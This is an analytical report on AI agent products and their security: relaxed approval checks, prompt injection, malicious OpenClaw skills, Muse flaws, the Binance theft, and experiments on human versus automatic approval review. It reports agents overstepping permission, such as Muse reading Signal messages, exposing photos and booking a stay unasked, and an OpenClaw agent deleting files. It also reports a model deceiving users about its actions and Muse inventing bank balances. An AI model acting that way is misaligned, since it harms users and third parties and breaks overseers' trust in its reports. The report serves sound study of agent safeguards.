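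Other checks have stayed in place. Operator, ChatGPT agent and Dots all ask before a purchase. Operator declined banking transactions, ChatGPT agent refused bank transfers, and Dots leaves money transfers to the user. One rule may have become stricter. When Dots launched in September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that a dot would ask before changing a password, but by December OpenAI was telling users to take over and change it themselves. The later wording may only describe the same rule more fully.

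Users can also waive more of the remaining checks. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings for connected apps that range from asking before ChatGPT reads anything to taking every supported action without asking. OpenAI labels the least strict setting as carrying elevated risk and offers it only for some individual apps or accounts. An approval prompt may also include an "Always allow" button, but not for actions that need extra safety review or for people in company-managed workspaces. However, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, whoever builds a company agent can change its approval rules, which by default require a person's consent before the agent changes anything in a connected app.

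Rivals offer similar choices. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a "Skip all approvals" setting that lets Claude act without asking and without automatic checks, though some websites still require approval each time. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an option to authorise a function for the rest of a session. xAI's instructions for its Grok Bot exist in two undated versions. In the stricter version, users enter passwords and verification codes themselves, while in *Use Grok Bot* the bot signs in with a saved login. If the stricter version came first, xAI made the same change as OpenAI.

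OpenAI started with tight limits and relaxed them over three and a half years, nearly the opposite of what we would expect in a race for scale. Competition may still have sped up the relaxation, but so may better defences. In July 2025 OpenAI said it would keep adjusting how much oversight the agent needed, to make it more useful while keeping it safe. Dots runs on GPT-6 Astra, which resisted indirect attacks far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. The added exposure of an assistant that reads mail all day may offset some of that improvement, but probably not all of it.

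### The Model Context Protocol and the supply of connectors

In 2023, a company that wanted a ChatGPT plugin had to provide a technical description of its service and a short file explaining in plain language what the service did. ChatGPT's model used that explanation to determine when to use the plugin. OpenAI used its own format but expected open standards to emerge. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024.

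Under the protocol, a service connects to an assistant through a small program called a server. When the assistant contacts the server, the server returns a list of functions, such as searching messages or creating a calendar event, with a description of each and the information it requires. The model picks a function and fills in that information. The assistant's software then sends the request and adds the result to the text the model is reading.

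Linking 5 assistants to 100 services separately takes 500 integrations, but a shared protocol reduces that to 105, one for each assistant and each service. Each new service then needs one integration instead of five, and a small company can reach every compatible assistant without negotiating with their makers. OpenAI also supports the protocol. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a database hosted by MIT, records that the company offers full support for custom connectors on its business plans.

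The protocol reduced the work of adding abilities much more than the work of finding out whether they are safe together. A person with 10 connectors has 45 possible pairs, and the dangerous pair may be one that reads strangers' messages and one that reads private files. Connectors' descriptions are another opening for attack, because the model reads them and the connectors' authors write them.

Makers might be expected to boast about how many connectors they have. A simple test is whether a launch page prints a total.

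None of the pages for plugins, Operator, ChatGPT agent and ChatGPT Work does so. OpenAI instead names familiar companies, 12 for the first plugins and seven for Operator. The ChatGPT Work directory shows connectors for Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and others.

OpenAI has put more effort into helping people find connectors. ChatGPT can suggest relevant ones during a conversation, and Shipper (2026) reports in *Vibe Check* that OpenAI offered developers a directory and automatic recommendations to help users find their apps. This fits the theory that sellers try to attract developers as well as users. Users may also connect an account because ChatGPT suggested it mid-task, when the extra risk is easy to overlook.

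A count of connectors would be a poor measure of exposure, because a single connector can do many things. Mistral notes that the connector for Linear, a project-tracking service, contains dozens of functions. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), ChatGPT's iCloud Mail connector can search and read mail, manage drafts and send messages. That connector alone gives ChatGPT access to private data, a way to send it out, and exposure to untrusted content, since anybody can write to the inbox.

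### What the demonstrations show

Launch examples show which tasks a seller expects to attract buyers. The count below covers 17 examples from OpenAI: five specific tasks from Operator's launch, the three requests that open the ChatGPT agent announcement, four scheduled tasks for ChatGPT Work, and the five everyday tasks in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

A task needs private access if the assistant must consult the user's records, such as mail, bills or calendars. A delivery address or card number that the user could enter at the checkout does not count. A task needs open input if the assistant must read something an outsider wrote. In the strict count, a task involves outbound action only if the assistant sends, buys, books, submits or publishes something. The loose count also includes loading a web page, which can be enough to leak data.

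| Launch | Tasks counted | Need all three, strict count | Need all three, loose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| ChatGPT Work | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dots | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 3 | 5 |

Most of the examples for Operator were shopping tasks. In the live demonstration described in Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025), a user uploads a photograph of a handwritten grocery list and asks Operator to buy everything from Instacart. This task requires open input and outbound action but no search through private records. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) points out that people could already do all the demonstrated tasks easily without AI.

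The launch examples for ChatGPT agent mostly kept private data separate from purchases. One request combined the user's calendar with recent news, and another involved buying ingredients for a Japanese breakfast. *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, by the campaign group Privacy International, similarly divides the examples into research on public information and work on personal data through connectors. *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch*, by firesidealpha, describes the central demonstration of ChatGPT Work as turning a spreadsheet into slides and then into a web page to share, which requires no text written by strangers.

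The Dots announcement has the clearest example of an errand that needs the full bundle. The dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. It needs the purchase record, the shop's website and a way to submit the request. The other errand that strictly needs the full bundle is rearranging volunteers' shifts, assuming the dot must write to the volunteers.

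The apparent rise from Operator to Dots is fragile. Counting card and address details as private access would raise the strict total from 3 to 7 and give Operator the highest share, with three of its five tasks. The samples are also tiny, and OpenAI's marketing staff chose the examples. The more robust result is that most of the examples do not need all three abilities on the strict count, even under this wider definition.

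The three abilities may complement each other more strongly in an ordinary inbox than in the advertisements. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's trial of Dots for the newsletter Platformer. Newton's dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped with an insurance form by finding a lease and researching city websites. The first two tasks need all three abilities on the strict count, and the insurance form also does on the loose count. Work correspondence involves private records, other people's messages and replies almost by definition.

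Even so, several of these errands would be possible with a narrower design. A dot could request the television refund with permission to contact only that shop, and Newton's dot could have drafted the refusal for him to send.

### How reviewers and benchmarks treat restraint

Reviewers praise Dots for its initiative. Ortiz had been sceptical of agents and rarely found a helpful use for one, but changed her mind when a dot began to send useful observations without further instructions. TechRadar's reviewer, in the headline of *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*, calls what the assistant does unasked the best thing about having one. Newton found Dots capable and intuitive, and it impressed him more than any other agent he had tried. By these standards, an assistant that waits for instructions and asks before each step would rate poorly, no matter how safe it was.

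Security writers do examine the limits. Xcelcor advises readers to make the dot ask before it opens each new site, to start with accounts where a mistake would do little harm, and to leave bank accounts for later. This advice covers settings but gives buyers no score for comparing assistants. These few articles are not a representative sample of reviews, so they illustrate a pattern but don't show how common it is.

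In its launch announcement for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported results from eight benchmarks, covering expert questions, mathematics, data science, spreadsheets, investment banking, web research, website tasks and general office work. All eight measure how much the agent can do, and none gives credit for refusing a hostile instruction or for using no more data than a task requires. OpenAI discussed prompt injection at length in the same announcement, but gave no success rate for attacks.

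The AI Agent Index uses a standard format to record what makers disclose about safety. Its entry for ChatGPT agent covers approval rules, ways to stop the agent, the separation of its computer from the user's, and OpenAI's training against prompt injection. The researchers found no known incidents. However, the injection tests they list used OpenAI's own internal data, and the only outside testing they record is SecureBio's, on biological risks. A buyer in 2025 could therefore learn which safeguards existed but had no independent figure for how well they resisted attack. The tests published in 2026 have begun to provide such figures. A single entry cannot show how OpenAI's disclosure compares with that of other makers.

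### Subscriptions and commissions

OpenAI has usually sold new abilities to its highest-paying customers first. Operator was available only to subscribers paying $200 a month (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Operator*). Subscribers on the $20 plan got similar abilities 175 days later with ChatGPT agent, with a limit of 40 messages a month compared with 400 on the $200 plan. Dots reached the $20 plan 64 days after the $200 plan, at no extra charge.

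The reasons OpenAI gave for starting small also changed. It promised to extend Operator once it was confident of the product's "safety and usability at scale". When Ortiz asked why Dots was limited at first, chief executive Sam Altman said Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a slower rollout would help OpenAI and users learn how people used it. OpenAI attributed the December expansion to greater efficiency. Price tiers can limit how many people are exposed to an early flaw, but the one for Dots seems to have had as much to do with the cost of running it.

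A subscription gives the seller no extra money when the assistant acts, and heavy use raises the seller's computing costs. The seller mainly needs people to keep subscribing, and an assistant that only searches and drafts might achieve that if it saved enough time. Forlini reports that OpenAI also plans to charge for additional dots, which would reward it for persuading people to delegate more work.

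Commissions create a more direct incentive. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. A free assistant that cannot buy anything would earn no commission. With a hypothetical cut of 2%, a user would have to spend $1,000 a month through the assistant to bring in as much as a $20 monthly subscription. If approval prompts led the user to abandon a tenth of that spending, the assistant's maker would lose $2 a month in commission, whereas a company selling subscriptions would lose nothing directly.

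Some of those abandoned purchases would be mistakes or fraud, which later cost money in refunds and complaints, so a seller paid by commission also has reasons to keep a check on payments. It has less reason to protect data that isn't involved in a sale. Commissions may also bias an assistant against the buyer's interests, since the shop that pays the largest commission may not offer the best deal. Shops had an interest in agents before Meta's plan. When OpenAI launched Operator in 2025, it promised companies that worked with the agent higher conversion, meaning that more of their visitors would buy.

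### Competition or common demand

OpenAI launched Dots 21 days after Meta launched Muse, but the timing does not mean that OpenAI copied Meta, because OpenAI had already combined connectors, a browser and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT agent more than a year earlier. A source at OpenAI told Forlini that the company had frozen most major launches for two weeks so that it could release everything at its annual developer conference, where it launched Dots. Competition may still have affected the final weeks before the launch or the marketing.

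Sellers could also have developed similar products independently because people want them. In 2023 OpenAI said that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch. But that June, Willison reported that Altman had been quoted as saying plugins had not yet shown product-market fit, meaning that they had not found a large group of customers who wanted them. Willison himself used ChatGPT's browser and code tools every day but had not kept using any outside plugin. OpenAI kept building connections anyway, either because it expected better models to make them useful or because it feared that a rival would build them first, and its launches are consistent with both motives.

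Dots reached the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland nine weeks after the US. Forlini suspected that strict privacy law was the reason, and Ortiz later attributed the delay to the time regulatory approvals took. Neither reports that OpenAI removed any capabilities in order to get those approvals, so the delay reveals little about product design.

OpenAI was willing to hold back a model it did not trust, but it still gave Dots all three abilities. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Dots launched less than a day after the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, which included the model regularly deceiving users about what it had done. With Muse already on sale, OpenAI launched Dots on the older GPT-6 Astra, which it considered much better aligned.

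## Case histories: OpenClaw, Muse and the Binance theft

Launch records show what sellers were willing to offer, but not how people react when an assistant misbehaves. Three cases from 2026 provide some evidence of that. OpenClaw, a free assistant that anyone could install, became very popular while researchers were finding serious flaws in it. Meta then built a similar product for the general public and advertised it as safe. In October, thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance hijacked one of the company's AI tools.

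### OpenClaw

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It ran on the user's own computer and connected a language model to WhatsApp. Users could text it instructions from a phone, and it would run commands, change files or contact online services. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent software and uses OpenClaw as its main example, credits it with opening such agents to people who cannot program. In January 2026 the project added ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons called skills, where anyone could publish a skill without having its code reviewed first.

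The usual measure of OpenClaw's popularity is its stars, or public bookmarks, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Willison counted more than 114,000 when the project was two months old, which he found especially striking because OpenClaw was awkward to set up. His count is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' chronology, in which the project gained its first 60,000 or so stars in the four days to 2 February, but growth was unusually fast on either account. On 3 March OpenClaw became the most-starred software project on GitHub, with 250,829 stars.

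Criminals also published skills on ClawHub. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills there and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. The number of malicious skills found later rose to 1,184 as the investigation widened. Users installed these skills themselves, so the attackers did not have to get a message into anyone's inbox. The 12% is a share of the skills on offer, not of installations. If most users stuck to a few popular, legitimate skills, far fewer than 12% of installations would have been dangerous.

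OpenClaw's own code also had flaws. One, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, let a hostile website hijack the connection to a user's assistant. A public tracker added nine security entries from 18 to 21 March.

The best-known accident involved no attacker. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion, but removing outbound action would not have.

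Growth did slow down, as the figures in Li and colleagues show.

| Period in 2026 | Average new stars per day |
|---|---|
| 29 January to 2 February | 15,000 |
| 2 February to 3 March | 6,600 |
| 3 March to 24 March | 4,000 |
| 24 March to late April | Under 1,000 |

Adoption probably slowed, but the security problems may have had little to do with it. The sharpest drop came just after the March burst of security entries, while the press was giving more attention to OpenClaw's vulnerabilities, but growth had already fallen by more than half before March. The third period also depended heavily on a craze in China, where traffic rose by 1,436% in a month, and crazes end whether or not a product is secure. GitHub stars are also a poor way to detect people leaving, because someone who uninstalls OpenClaw has no particular reason to go back and remove a star.

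Other programmers' reactions are more informative. Li and colleagues classify more than 50 products derived from OpenClaw and find that the changes concentrate on security, how the assistant carries out tasks, and where it runs. Evidently many developers thought the original was too risky and that somebody would want a safer version, though that doesn't show many people did. None of the eight agent systems the study compares, including OpenClaw, both runs on the user's own machine and offers the security a large company would expect.

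Li and colleagues think the choices that made OpenClaw easy to use (control by text message, full access to the computer, an open marketplace) also created its worst vulnerabilities. This is convincing for access to the computer, which makes the assistant useful but also makes a hijacked one dangerous. It is less convincing for the marketplace, because somebody could have checked skills before publication without making the assistant less capable, although the work would have been tedious and slowed growth.

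The large AI companies responded mainly to OpenClaw's popularity. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and the project announced a foundation to look after the software. Meta set out to make its own version.

### How Meta designed Muse

The Reuters journalist Paul (2026) reports in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* that people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by mid-November, about ten weeks after its US launch, making it one of the fastest-growing apps on record. Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, as Paul had reported on launch day, and designed it to reach a person's email, calendar, payments, health and shopping apps, and smart home. Muse also browses the web, sends mail and buys things, so it combines private data access with outbound action.

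The main difference from OpenClaw is that Muse runs in Meta's own data centres, where each user gets a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. A second program called Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine but apart from Muse, and controls what Muse can send out. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, describes these as protections "that no other agent provides".

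| Protection | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure VM | Each user's Muse has its own cloud computer and browser, closed to other users' agents | Hostile emails and web pages still reach the assistant inside |
| Sentinel | Allows an outbound action, blocks it, or asks the user | Harm from actions it allows, and anything Muse reads without sending |
| Hidden credentials | Muse can use passwords and cards without seeing them | Misuse of an account that is already open |
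| Permissions | The user chooses which services to connect, and can let Muse read mail without sending any | Broad permissions that the user grants without understanding them |
| Confidential VM (promised) | Encrypts the whole machine with a key that only the user holds | Hostile text, which Muse would still have to read |

Sentinel provides the supervision that Meta's Rule of Two requires for such a product. This has an advantage over a model that checks its own actions, because an attacker who takes control of Muse still has to get data past a separate program. How much this helps depends on what Sentinel lets through. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start approving them by reflex, so Muse asks for approval of sensitive actions but proceeds with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. A clever attacker would try to disguise a theft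 as one of these lower-risk tasks.

Meta promised the Confidential VM for later in 2026. It does not seem to have shipped by early December, although the year was not yet over. It would mostly protect users from Meta itself and from anyone who broke into Meta's systems. It would do little about prompt injection, because a hostile instruction works just as well on an encrypted machine. Meta launched before its strongest privacy protection was ready, but that protection would not have prevented most of what went wrong.

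### What went wrong with Muse

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Paul that the company put off an April release of Muse to make it more secure, and that the extra work had let it "hit the minimum bar we needed to". Employees were still reporting problems in launch week. When one tester asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it got around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos. Another employee had found Muse so helpful in arranging a honeymoon in Indonesia that it had become "the third participant".

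Engineers were also hurrying to repair the virtual machines. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, describes several flaws that Meta found in the weeks before launch. A VM escape is an attack that breaks out of one virtual machine into the system that runs it, or into other people's virtual machines. According to Koebler's source at Meta, at least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal databases. The repairs began on 27 August, less than two weeks before launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends" according to an internal post, so some of the work probably continued after the public started using Muse.

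The source, a single anonymous person, called the protections "half-baked" and said that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. The internal post confirms that the work was rushed, but we can't tell from it whether the repairs were any good. Koebler points out that a security push before a big launch is not necessarily unusual, and Meta did find these flaws before release. Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

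Later in September, an outside researcher reported another flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. Meta added a clearer safety warning to the app in response, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026).

In November Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour since the launch. The most revealing came from an employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she had not connected Signal to Muse. Signal encrypts messages so that others can't read them in transit. A colleague worked out that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Encryption doesn't prevent this kind of access, because the phone has to decrypt a message to show its text in a notification, and any app with access to notifications can then read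 it.

Staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, helped Paul reproduce the problem. Muse read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone, and through screenshots and accessibility settings on an Apple laptop. An iPhone blocked the same requests. In both successful cases, Muse bypassed Meta's connector system and relied on permissions from its initial setup.

Meta responded that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. This may be technically correct, since the user goes through the setup. But someone who lets an app see notifications may be thinking of calendar alerts, not every private message that appears on the screen. The sister never agreed to anything, and her words reached an AI assistant even though she chose an encrypted service. This is the kind of externality the theory predicts.

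Other posts are harder to interpret. One employee's Muse interrupted a chat about fishing weather to give him balances at two banks, though he had never discussed banking with it. He feared the balances belonged to another customer. Paul could not establish whether Muse was leaking real data or inventing it. Meta said that many of these messages were hallucinations, or things the model had made up, and that it had already dealt with them. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Muse team member's explanation to colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it apparently made something up when it had nothing to report.

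If that explanation is right, no stranger's bank balance leaked, but it is still awkward for Meta, which promotes Muse for the same initiative that reviewers liked in Dots. An assistant that has to start conversations to keep people interested will sometimes start a bad one. According to Constantin, an employee also said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, which a hallucination about bank balances would not explain. Meta says Muse checks with the user before it makes a purchase, so if the employee's account is accurate, that check failed.

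Meta called the examples "isolated incidents". *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company later said its employees test different versions of Muse from the public's and often see features unavailable elsewhere. This could well explain some of the stranger messages, but it explains the Signal result less well, because people outside Meta got it too.

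### Two readings of Muse's success

Meta probably expected buyers to care about security. It gave up several months in a competitive market. In June it hired the founders of Virtue AI, which makes security tools for AI (Axios, *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). It also offers researchers up to $300,000 for finding a VM escape. According to The National (2026), Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, described Muse on launch day as safe, secure and private, and critics had faulted earlier Meta products for lacking those qualities. Given its history, Meta may need to reassure people before they will give it access to their inboxes.

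Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cites Muse's protections when he dismisses calls for industry-wide safety standards. He argues that companies already have incentives to build safe products because they need consumers' trust and want to avoid legal trouble. This is close to Akerlof's argument about brand names, and the Signal case illustrates its weakness. The employee found out that Muse had read her sister's message only because Muse happened to mention it, and she would otherwise have had no reason to complain.

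The less flattering reading is that Meta did enough to launch and relied on people not looking much further. Shah's phrase about a minimum bar and the late rush to repair the virtual machines both fit this reading. Meta also kept adding abilities. Eight days after launch, it announced that it was expanding a test feature that makes phone calls, and by 23 September Muse had topped the US iOS download chart, according to Pearl (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does.

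The growth figures support the second reading less than they seem to. Muse is free for most purposes, and Meta promoted it heavily to the more than 3.6 billion people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ten million downloads is under 0.3% of that number. Meta says about a quarter of the people who set up an account return each day, a rate Paul describes as strong. But the downloads figure appeared in the same article as the Signal story, so it cannot show how people reacted to that story. The September reports of exposed photos and a security flaw did not stop Muse from reaching a large audience, though most of that audience may never have read them.

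Meta brought Muse to the UK, with support for local shops and travel services, within a week of Paul's November article (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*). The article did not stop the launch, but this is weak evidence that Meta was unconcerned, because a launch in a new country takes long preparation.

The most plausible account combines the two readings. Meta treats security as necessary for selling the full bundle, and has spent heavily on it. It has shown much less interest in selling a narrower product, except that users can let Muse read mail without sending it. The share of users who choose that setting would be better evidence of demand for restraint than download counts. Otherwise Meta responded to problems with repairs, a warning and explanations. The clearest new limit on what agents can read came from Apple, which changed its operating system in November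 to give people more control over agents' use of data, after a columnist for Inc. magazine accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac.

### The Binance theft

Neither OpenClaw nor Muse had caused the kind of disaster that Willison expected to change people's minds. In September 2025 he told The Economist that "we’ve not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of" prompt injection, and worried that people might not take the risk seriously until that happened. He also predicted that 2026 would bring a coding-agent security disaster comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

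In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was the AI tool, which Binance itself was using, and that the attackers needed no AI for the rest of the operation.

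The sum is far larger than Willison had in mind, but it would be a mistake to blame an AI assistant for all of it. Thieves were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before such tools existed, and sham job interviews exploit people. The tool's share of the loss depends on whether the thieves could have succeeded without it, perhaps more slowly or by deceiving one more employee.

For the argument about full bundles, the most important details are how the hackers took control of the tool and what it had permission to do. If they planted instructions in something the tool read, this was the kind of attack Willison warned about. If they stole an employee's login and gave the tool orders, it was a more familiar kind of break-in, and better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. If the tool could read internal secrets and also reach outside systems, the theft would be a strong argument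 for separating those abilities. A tool that could only search documents might have helped the thieves find their way around, and the lesson would be to limit private access. Unless the tool's exact permissions are known, the case supports general caution but not a specific restriction.

Binance, unlike most consumers, had a great deal of its own money at stake. If it still gave the tool dangerous permissions, that was more likely because it misjudged the risk than because it didn't care. In that case, better information might have helped, while making the company bear more of the loss might not have changed much.

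Makers of consumer assistants have not obviously pulled back since the theft. Muse reached the UK about a month later, and OpenAI went ahead with its December expansion of Dots. Both companies had surely begun this work before the theft, though, and about five weeks is too little time to judge its effect. Companies that use such tools internally have the most reason to learn from the theft, and they may have cut back their tools' permissions without announcing it. Consumers might reasonably see little connection between an attack on an exchange and an assistant that rearranges dinner plans.

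### Why the cases need a comparison

All three cases became known because something striking happened. Journalists do not report routine successes such as a correct hotel booking, and many of Paul's examples came from an internal group set up for employees to report faults. A company that encourages such reports, or pays outsiders to find flaws, may look worse than one that does neither.

A large user base also makes news stories a poor guide to how common a fault is. Suppose 10 million people have Muse accounts and a quarter of them use it on a given day. A fault that affects one in 100,000 users per day would still hit 25 people daily, enough for a steady supply of news stories, even though someone who used Muse every day would wait about 270 years on average to encounter it. A fault a hundred times more common could produce the same number of stories if most people never noticed it. Only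 a rate, such as incidents per thousand users per month, could distinguish these cases.

The cases also lack a comparison group. We don't know how many users would have left without an incident, or whether similar people using a more restrained product would have avoided harm. Muse allows one partial comparison, because it could read Signal messages on Android phones but not on iPhones, where Apple's system blocked it. If iPhone users were just as satisfied and returned just as often, that would suggest this access mattered little to users. iPhone and Android users differ in other ways, so the comparison would be imperfect, but Meta presumably has the data to make it.

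## Experiments on how users handle permission requests

Experiments can measure how often people stop an assistant from doing harm, which news reports about Muse and OpenClaw can't show. Much of this research is on coding assistants, which may ask for approval dozens of times in a session.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

For the experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do programming work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

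Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The sampling error on the testers' refusal rate is about two percentage points either way.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused six that auto mode let through. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so in this test human review added almost nothing to a reasonably good automatic check.

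The usual explanation for approving dangerous commands is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing too many of them. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may instead come from hasty testers reaching their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command even early in the session. Many of them must have either not read the request or not understood it.

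The true figure for people at work may be higher, because the testers had no files of their own at risk and an engineer working on an employer's live database has more reason to be careful. The testers' level of expertise is also unclear. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while the caption of a chart that Willison describes calls them developers.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and an assistant that can work unattended for hours is easier to sell. This interest doesn't make the experiment wrong, but an independent repetition with people working on their own projects would be very useful.

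A high catch rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a reviewer that refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, reports that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9% to 30%, which is consistent with the 11% in the August experiment.

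### How auto mode became the default

Auto mode's reviewer, a second model, checks only riskier actions, including system commands, web requests and the use of connectors. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the current project, go ahead without review. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the assistant's explanations or the material the assistant has read, so a hijacked assistant can't persuade it to approve an action. If the reviewer refuses, the assistant looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

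In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the automated reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not obviously agreed to let the assistant overwrite the project's history. The same problem would arise with an assistant told to "deal with my inbox". Users who review the assistant's actions themselves at least know what they meant by the instruction.

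Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a research preview that began in March. Anthropic then recommended it to people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, and conceded that it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Hall's *PSA* (2026) on the news site 9to5Mac. Users can switch back. Anthropic had evidently concluded that few users reviewed every action carefully.

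Its usage data gives some support to this view. Users approved about 93% of prompts according to the March article and 97% according to the August one. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because if one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. A comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the work plans Claude presents, so they evidently do read what the assistant shows them when they can judge it and care about the answer.

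Auto mode added protection for the many users who had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some system commands in advance, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

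Cursor, a rival coding tool, has also introduced automatic review. In *Auto review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Both companies sell tools that act autonomously, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it does suggest the problem is not limited to one product.

### Autonomy and experience

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the text of the same research in The Greek Courier, reports that experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns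 compared with 5% for beginners.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to letting the assistant work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is sensible for code, since a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but much less suitable for outbound actions such as sending email.

Experience may not be the whole cause either. When Anthropic collected these figures, everyone started with manual approval and had to find the setting that turned it off, so some of the apparent growth in trust could be users learning that the setting existed.

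### What developers say they approve

Surveys of developers outside Anthropic are consistent with this, although they rely on self-reported behaviour. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Only 21% did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files. The share was highest, at 36%, for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, through which private data would leave.

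Developers who reviewed code closely were not much more careful about approvals. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code can still be inspected after the agent writes it, but a command may read a secret or contact a website without leaving any trace in the code.

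Knowing about security incidents didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This knowledge probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more prompts, though the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Still, the result gives little reason to expect publicity about attacks to change what users click.

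Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and how rushed they were. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. An "Always allow" button treats even one hurried click as a permanent preference.

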